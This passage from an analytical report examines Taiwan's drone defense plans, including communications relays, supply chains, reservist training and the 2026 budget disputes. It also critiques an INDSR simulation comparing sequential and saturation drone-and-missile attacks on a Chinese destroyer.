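| Where the PLA gathers and loads its forces | Long-endurance drones that are hard to detect | Track the force and disrupt it before or during the crossing |
| From the median line to the waters near Taiwan | Medium- and long-range drones, USVs | Find and attack ships |
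| Near the shore and on the beaches | FPV drones and loitering munitions in large numbers | Overwhelm the landing force |
| Around Taiwan's own bases and cities | Guns, short-range interceptors, interceptor drones | Stop the first drones and missiles cheaply, saving Patriot and Taiwanese Tien Kung missiles |

Longer-range drones cost more. Those that can search 60 kilometers out to sea need more fuel, better sensors and links that work beyond the horizon, so Taiwan could buy far fewer of them than FPV drones. The weapons that Taiwan can most easily afford in bulk can therefore join the battle only at the end. If too few of the longer-range drones and boats survived, the PLA's ships would reach the beaches largely intact.

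To disrupt the force before it sails, Taiwan would have to send drones close to the Chinese coast during a crisis, and China could call this the first attack. If Taiwan waited until China fired first, it might already have lost some of those drones.

Tang warns that drones can't solve every military problem. In Tang's view, they can't replace fighters in the contest for control of the air, artillery in sustained bombardment or armored forces in taking and holding ground, but should make these forces more effective and link them together. But Tang also says that going all out for drones is absolutely the right direction for Taiwan, whose resources are limited. Tang doesn't suggest how to divide the budget between drones and everything else, which is the choice Taiwan's politicians have to make.

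### Keeping the drones and their crews connected

In the 2022 special issue, Tzeng Yi-suo proposes using drones to carry communications as well as to scout and attack. Bombing would probably destroy many of Taiwan's radio masts and cables. Drones with radios, which Tzeng calls the poor country's satellites, could replace them by passing messages from one aircraft to the next until they reached a working base station. If the PLA shot down one drone, software on the others would reroute the messages.

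Tzeng's main example is a converted Chinese Wing Loong drone that restored mobile service after floods in Henan in 2021. It flew about 1,200 kilometers to provide coverage over some 50 square kilometers, and 2,572 users connected in under two hours. That area equals a circle with a radius of only 4 kilometers, and nobody was jamming the drone or shooting at it.

Tzeng estimates that a few drones, each carrying two Taiwanese army radios, could handle voice traffic for a combined-arms battalion. Sending video over long distances takes more power, and the heavier batteries and extra heat shorten flight time. An enemy could also fake satellite-navigation signals or set up false relays to read and alter messages. Tzeng recommends encryption, identity checks on every drone and a large reserve of aircraft. Another suggestion is to let attack drones analyze their own pictures, so that they transmit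 less for the enemy to jam.

Chen suggests a simpler relay, a hovering drone powered through a cable. It can't move far, but it needs no runway and can stay up for a long time without landing to recharge. It can also drop into a shelter when shells or missiles are coming.

In the June 2026 *Defense Security Brief*, Tseng Min-chen, a different INDSR researcher, describes how Ukraine kept its civilian networks running. The article is about telephones, the internet and public services, but drone units need working communications too. By May 2024 the war had damaged about a quarter of Ukraine's fixed-line networks and more than 4,300 mobile base stations. Phone companies let each other's customers use their networks, and the largest company installed nearly 200,000 batteries. Starlink satellite terminals restored service where ground equipment had failed.

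Tseng wants Taiwan to back up its undersea cables with microwave links, satellites and portable stations placed around the island in advance. The advance placement is probably the most important part, because Ukraine received Starlink terminals after the invasion began, while a blockaded Taiwan might have to rely on what it already had.

### Who makes the parts

Chen gave two different accounts of Taiwan's drone industry in 2022. In March, Chen wrote that Taiwan had fairly complete supply chains for composite airframes, automatic controls and flight computers, and that home-built drones were a realistic choice. In a report that the Taipei Times covered in November, Chen was much more pessimistic, writing that Taiwan lacked raw materials and some key technologies, and that its small market led companies to buy engines and other major parts from outside. The accounts don't flatly contradict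 each other, since Taiwan could be good at making flight computers and still not make the engines its drones need.

By November, Chen could draw on Ukraine's experience. Civilian drones had helped Ukrainians find Russian convoys, and Taiwan had 78,000 registered civilian drones. But there were allegations that DJI's tracking technology had disabled Ukrainian drones and given their positions to Russian forces. DJI denied this and said the drones had probably had signal problems. Chen concluded that Taiwan must be able to make its civilian drones entirely at home if it wants to use them in a war. Even if the allegations are false, Taiwan has reason to replace Chinese parts, because a Chinese supplier could stop deliveries in a crisis. But that doesn't require making every part in Taiwan, and stockpiling engines from friendly countries might work nearly as well for less money.

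Chen also found gaps in Taiwan's drone fleet. In 2022 Taiwan had small scouting drones and the Chien Hsiang, a loitering munition that homes on radar signals, but it lacked transport drones, stealthy drones and decoys. Chen proposed turning retired F-5E fighters into decoys, much as INDSR expects China to do with its own old jets. Azerbaijan did something similar in 2020, when it sent unmanned An-2 biplanes to draw Armenian fire and then attacked the air-defense positions this revealed.

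### Who flies them

Drones also need trained operators. Harun Talha Ayanoglu, a visiting scholar at INDSR, argues in the June 2026 *Defense Security Brief* that drones could make Taiwan's reserves more useful. Nearly two million people are on the reserve rolls, but only about 700,000 are eligible for regular training, and only 100,000 to 110,000 receive it each year. Taiwan's population is aging, so the pool of conscripts will keep shrinking.

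Ukraine has trained many civilians as drone pilots, and those who play video games or work with computers have often done well. Ayanoglu cites estimates that drones account for nearly 80 percent of casualties. Those estimates come from a land front where the armies face each other at close range, so they are weak evidence of how well drones would sink ships.

South Korea is perhaps a better model, because it is making the change in peacetime. It plans to teach all its conscripts to fly drones and has set aside about $22.9 million for 11,184 small training drones, or roughly $2,000 each. Taiwan added drones to conscript training in 2025 and to reservists' refresher courses that October. It has bought about 850 small drones for the reserve brigades, about one for every 120 reservists trained in a year.

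The reservists mainly learn to scout and to correct artillery fire, which is sensible for people who may train for only two weeks every two years. These skills would help troops defending a beach or a city, but they would not give Taiwan a reserve of pilots able to hit moving ships through heavy jamming. Faster change looks unlikely, since Taiwan took five years to lengthen refresher training from five days to fourteen.

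Ayanoglu also says that China's leaders pay little attention to Taiwan's reserves, so the reserves add little to deterrence. The support for this is weak, because the main source is a 2017 study, from eight years before the drone training began, and the PLA may worry about things that Chinese officials don't discuss in public.

### What Taiwan has done

*De l'Ukraine au détroit de Taïwan* (Puel, 2026) describes Taiwan as having transformed its military doctrine by looking to Ukraine. Funding has lagged behind: the Cabinet asked for a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion over eight years, but the legislature approved an opposition version capped at NT$780 billion (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*). *Taiwan revives NT$210 billion drone procurement plan amid industry hopes and concerns* (Liao, 2026) reports that in May lawmakers removed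 everything meant for domestic industry and left only arms purchases. Chen's worries about supply were a reason to keep the domestic funding.

The Cabinet tried again on 18 June with a separate bill to spend NT$210 billion over six years on Taiwanese-made drones (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones*, 2026). On 27 August the legislature passed a drone bill that gives priority to Taiwanese-made systems. It caps spending at NT$240 billion in principle, but the government can spend more if lawmakers agree (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026).

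The new limit is higher than the Cabinet's June request, but it does not commit the government to buying any drones. Lawmakers had again chosen the opposition's version of the bill over the Cabinet's, and at the end of August *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* (Chuang, 2026) still described the six-year plan as uncertain.

The uncertainty matters because a company won't build an engine factory for an order that may never come. Yip (2026), in *‘Trusted and resilient’*, found in June that manufacturers have been looking abroad for the sales volume that Taiwan's market can't provide, but their high costs and lack of battlefield experience hold them back. Steady government orders would help with costs and with the small domestic market that Chen complained about in 2022.

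Taiwan's plans also include a drone battalion on Penghu, an island group in the strait about 50 kilometers west of the main island. From there, short-range drones could reach ships that are out of range from the main island's beaches. But Penghu is small and exposed, so the battalion would need shelters and its own stocks from the first day of a war.

A counter-drone network is due in 2027. If it relies mainly on guns, jamming and interceptor drones, it would help save expensive missiles, as Tang wants. Roy notes that drills with and against drones were already a large part of the Han Kuang exercises in August 2026.

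## INDSR's simulation of drones and missiles against a warship

In INDSR's October 2025 volume of wargame studies, Lin Chuan-kai and Tsai Cheng-han tested the idea of exhausting a warship's defenses with cheap drones. They simulated attacks on a Chinese destroyer in which decoy and attack drones arrived either together with four anti-ship missiles or ahead of them. The attack nearly always succeeded when the drones went ahead and nearly always failed when everything arrived together.

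### One destroyer, eight combinations

The destroyer patrols about 46 nautical miles (85 kilometers) north-northwest of Taiwan, with no aircraft to protect it. It has 48 long-range and 24 short-range air-defense missiles, a 130-millimeter gun, and a 30-millimeter gun for shooting down targets at close range. The scenario is a blockade rather than a landing, and Taiwan makes a limited strike to keep the ship away from its territorial waters. Lin and Tsai don't say whether China has already fired on anything.

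Taiwan has two types of drones. Type A drones are decoys that draw the ship's fire, and type B drones are loitering munitions that strike its important systems. The four subsonic missiles come from launchers on the coast. In a *sequential attack*, the decoys go first, then the attack drones and finally the missiles. In a *saturation attack*, Taiwan staggers the launches according to each weapon's speed so that all of them come within range of the ship's short-range missiles at the same time, though they don't necessarily hit the ship at the same time.

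Lin and Tsai tested a smaller and a larger number of both decoys and attack drones, disclosing only that the ratio between the two numbers is 3:4. With two kinds of attack, this made eight combinations. They ran each one 50 times in *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial wargame that several countries' armed forces also use. Chance affects whether each shot hits, so runs of the same combination can end differently.

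The simulated crew treats every drone and missile as a threat and fires at whatever comes within range. It fires once at a drone, checks the result and fires again if necessary, but it fires twice at an anti-ship missile before checking. Lin and Tsai count an attack as a success if the ship's damage reaches 50 percent on the software's scale, the point at which they consider the ship out of action.

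### What happened in the 400 runs

| Attack | Decoys | Attack drones | Successful runs | Anti-ship missiles that got through | All weapons intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Fewer | Fewer | 98% | 89.0% | 79.29% |
| Sequential | Fewer | More | 100% | 96.0% | 67.50% |
| Sequential | More | Fewer | 100% | 95.0% | 68.43% |
| Sequential | More | More | 96% | 88.5% | 60.80% |
| Saturation | Fewer | Fewer | 4% | 2.5% | 79.95% |
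| Saturation | Fewer | More | 10% | 2.5% | 69.50% |
| Saturation | More | Fewer | 12% | 4.5% | 71.14% |
| Saturation | More | More | 4% | 3.5% | 51.18% |

In total, sequential attacks succeeded in 197 of 200 runs and saturation attacks in 15 of 200. Of the 800 missiles Taiwan fired in each kind of attack, 737 got through in the sequential runs and 26 in the saturation runs.

The ship intercepted about the same share of weapons in both kinds of attack, averaging 69 percent in sequential attacks and 68 percent in saturation attacks. This rate is a poor guide to whether the ship survives because it counts a decoy and an anti-ship missile equally. In a hypothetical attack by 20 drones and four missiles, a ship might stop 16 of the 24 weapons. If all 16 are drones, all four missiles get through. If it stops 12 drones and all four missiles, the interception rate is the same but no missile hits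 the ship.

More drones did not steadily improve the results. The largest sequential attack had the lowest success rate of the four, and the largest saturation attack did no better than the smallest. Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. A combination that failed 6 percent of the time would succeed in all 50 runs about one time in 22, so we can't distinguish a 96 percent success rate from 100 percent with much confidence.

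The sequential attacks were also so successful that extra drones could hardly improve the results, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how many drones Taiwan needs. A better test of the effect of adding drones would use a target hard enough that the smaller attack often failed.

### Why the order might matter

Lin and Tsai attribute the result to the drones using up or suppressing the ship's defenses before the missiles arrive. This is plausible, but they don't report how many air-defense missiles the ship had left, which would have been the most direct check.

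The attack drones can also damage the ship. If they knocked out its radar, the missiles could get through even with plenty of ammunition left on the ship. Every combination included both types of drone, so we can't tell how much of the success came from empty launchers and how much from damaged equipment.

Lin and Tsai's own figures suggest that the drones did considerable damage. They define the "damage rate" as the share of the 50 runs in which the ship reached the 50 percent threshold. With 50 runs, that share must be a multiple of 2 percent, so the 79.71 percent they report for the smallest sequential attack is impossible. By this definition, the damage rate should also equal the success rate, which was 98 percent for the same attack. The published damage rates are probably the ship's average damage instead.

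In the saturation attack with fewer decoys and more attack drones, average damage was 28.17 percent, but only five missiles got through across all 50 runs. Even if each of those missiles had destroyed the ship in a separate run, together they would account for only 10 percentage points of the average. The other 18 points would have to come from the drones.

The simulation has no runs with missiles alone, so it can't show how much the drones added in either kind of attack. Runs with only decoys and missiles, and others with only attack drones and missiles, would help separate the two explanations.

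Lin and Tsai also doubt saturation attacks because weapons coming from different directions and distances at different speeds are hard to bring together on time. If some arrive early, the ship can deal with them one after another. This is a real problem, but it doesn't easily explain the simulated failures, because the saturation attacks were supposed to arrive together. Lin and Tsai don't report the actual arrival times. If the weapons didn't arrive together, the runs tested badly timed attacks rather than saturation.

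### What the statistics add

Lin and Tsai used two statistical tests to compare the four sequential combinations with the four saturation ones. One, the Mann-Whitney test, uses only the ranks of the eight results. Its p-value is the probability of a difference in ranks between the two groups at least as large as the one observed if the kind of attack had no effect.

Eight results can be divided into four from sequential attacks and four from saturation attacks in 70 ways. Only two of these divisions put all the sequential results above or all of them below the saturation results. An exact test therefore cannot give a two-sided p-value smaller than 2/70, or about 0.029.

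Lin and Tsai report p-values of 0.0294, 0.0286 and 0.0284 for missiles getting through, damage and success. These are the lowest the test can produce, apart from slight differences caused by approximation when results are tied. The test confirms that the two groups don't overlap but doesn't measure the size of the gap, so the p-values would have been about the same if every sequential attack had beaten every saturation attack by a single percentage point.

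The individual runs are much better evidence. The difference between 197 and 15 successes out of 200 is far too large to be luck, so the order of attack matters in this version of the software. Another thousand runs would make that result more precise, but they would not make the simulation more realistic.

Lin and Tsai take the p-values for the interception rate, 0.8876 and 0.6857, as a sign that the ship's defenses performed consistently. But with only four results on each side of each comparison, the tests could easily miss a moderate difference. When Taiwan used the larger numbers of both types of drone, the ship stopped 60.80 percent of the weapons in the sequential attack and 51.18 percent in the saturation attack.

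### What the simulation leaves out

Lin and Tsai exclude electronic warfare and assume that the drones can coordinate and resist jamming, which probably favors the attacker. A real destroyer could try to jam the drones or mislead the anti-ship missiles, and it would not need to fire a missile at any drone it stopped by jamming. These defenses would weaken both kinds of attack, but the sequential attack relies more on drones to use up the ship's ammunition.

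The simulated crew also has very little freedom. A real crew that recognized the decoys might ignore them, use its guns or save its missiles for later. Sending drones ahead would warn a real ship, giving it time to move away or call for help, but the simulation includes no other ship or aircraft that could help.

In the simulation, every weapon on both sides works perfectly, which is unrealistic but doesn't clearly favor either side. If each anti-ship missile had a 90 percent chance of working, all four would work in only about 66 percent of attacks, but the destroyer's radars and launchers could also break down.

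The software's default weapon data may be a more serious problem. Even with the same defaults, others cannot fully repeat the study, because Lin and Tsai withhold the numbers of drones. Another paper in the same INDSR volume shows how misleading the defaults can be. Heh Tzeng-yuan, who heads the institute's simulation division, compared Taiwan's new M1A2T tanks with its much older M60A3s. In the first 50 runs with each, the enemy destroyed 118 of 200 M1A2Ts and 111 of 200 M60A3s. The losses were similar because the software gave all the tanks the same protection.

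Heh considered this unrealistic and changed the settings. After the change, 65 percent of the M1A2Ts were lost against twice as many enemy vehicles, compared with 87 percent of the M60A3s. The defaults may be better for ships, because the software is strongest at air and sea combat, but Lin and Tsai did not test whether their result holds under different settings. Even a few runs that varied the destroyer's accuracy would have helped.

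INDSR's first simulation volume, from 2023, included Hsieh's *The Unparalleled Shield in the Indo-Pacific*, which examines how well advanced destroyers cope with missile saturation attacks. INDSR warned readers that the volume's data came from public sources, that the researchers had invented the scenarios and that the main purpose was to show what the software could do. The same caution is appropriate for the 2025 study, whose Chinese title calls it a preliminary exploration.

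### Does the result contradict Tang?

Tang's article in INDSR's biweekly report recommends saturation, which Lin and Tsai found to be the worse method. This is mostly a difference in how they use the word. Tang means sending more drones than the defenses can handle, while Lin and Tsai mean all the weapons arriving at once. A thousand drones attacking in waves would be saturation in Tang's sense but a sequential attack in Lin and Tsai's.

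Lanchester's square law, under which an attacker does worse by sending its force in separate groups, assumes that the defenders never run out of ammunition and that all the attackers are equally valuable. Neither assumption holds in Lin and Tsai's simulation, so the result doesn't contradict the law, though it also seems to. Their destroyer has 72 missiles, and Taiwan can accept losing most of its drones if the four anti-ship missiles get through.

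A simultaneous attack is more likely to overwhelm a ship's defenses with too many targets at once, while an attack in waves is more likely to exhaust the ship's missiles. Which method works better depends on the ship and the size of the attack, so a single wargame with one destroyer can't establish a general rule.

### Keane's 15 to 20 percent

Lin and Tsai cite Jack Keane's claim that critical losses of 15 to 20 percent could stop an invasion, though his original words were vaguer. The transcript of the February 2025 hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Protecting American Interests in a Convergent Global Threat Environment* (2026), shows that Keane gave the figure after Representative Seth Moulton asked whether an officer on a Taiwanese beach should prefer a $13 billion aircraft carrier or 650,000 drones at $20,000 each.

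Keane chose the drones. He said he had played several wargames of a Chinese invasion, and that stopping it took a "15 to 20 percent impact", which he had first given as 10 to 15 percent. He said uncrewed vessels above and below the water could provide that impact. He did not say that it meant losses, either in general or of a particular kind of ship. It could also have meant delay or some other change in how the games went.

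The prepared testimony by Keane (2025), in *Securing American Interests Against Global Threats*, makes the more modest claim that such vessels could begin to reduce China's advantages over American forces in the western Pacific. It does not include the 15 to 20 percent figure. Keane gave no details of the wargames behind that figure, so Taiwan shouldn't use it as a target for how many ships to sink.

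The simulation can't provide the missing number either. It models an attack on a lone destroyer on patrol, not on a transport with escorts. Multiplying a 98 percent success rate by the number of attacks Taiwan could make would assume that every attack took place under the same conditions, and that Taiwan still had the drones, missiles and target information it needed after China's opening bombardment.

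### Follow-up work

In later studies, Lin and Tsai want to simulate formations of ships, attacks in several waves and from several directions, and uncrewed surface vessels working with aerial drones. They also want to include the defender's countermeasures and test the American "Hellscape" idea. Countermeasures should probably come first, because a few runs with jamming could show whether sequential attacks keep their large advantage.

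In their 2024 volume, Lin and colleagues said the War Room planned to publish simulations every year. As of early December 2026, INDSR does not appear to have published a 2026 volume or a follow-up to the anti-ship study.

The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) is a related American project on a different weapon, long-range underwater drones. In November 2025, former officials, scholars and industry experts spent two days in a war game exploring how the United States might use these drones in a war over Taiwan. Such a game can show how people would use a new weapon, but it can't measure success rates as 400 computer runs can. The organizers called for more modeling, technical experiments and live exercises.

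Taiwan's armed forces could test Lin and Tsai's result with better information. Tu and Yu explain in *Creating Victorious Condition* that the military mainly uses its own simulation tools, which are harder to operate than the commercial wargame and contain sensitive data. It could run the same eight combinations with its own estimates of Chinese radars, missiles and jamming, although it would have good reason to keep the results secret.
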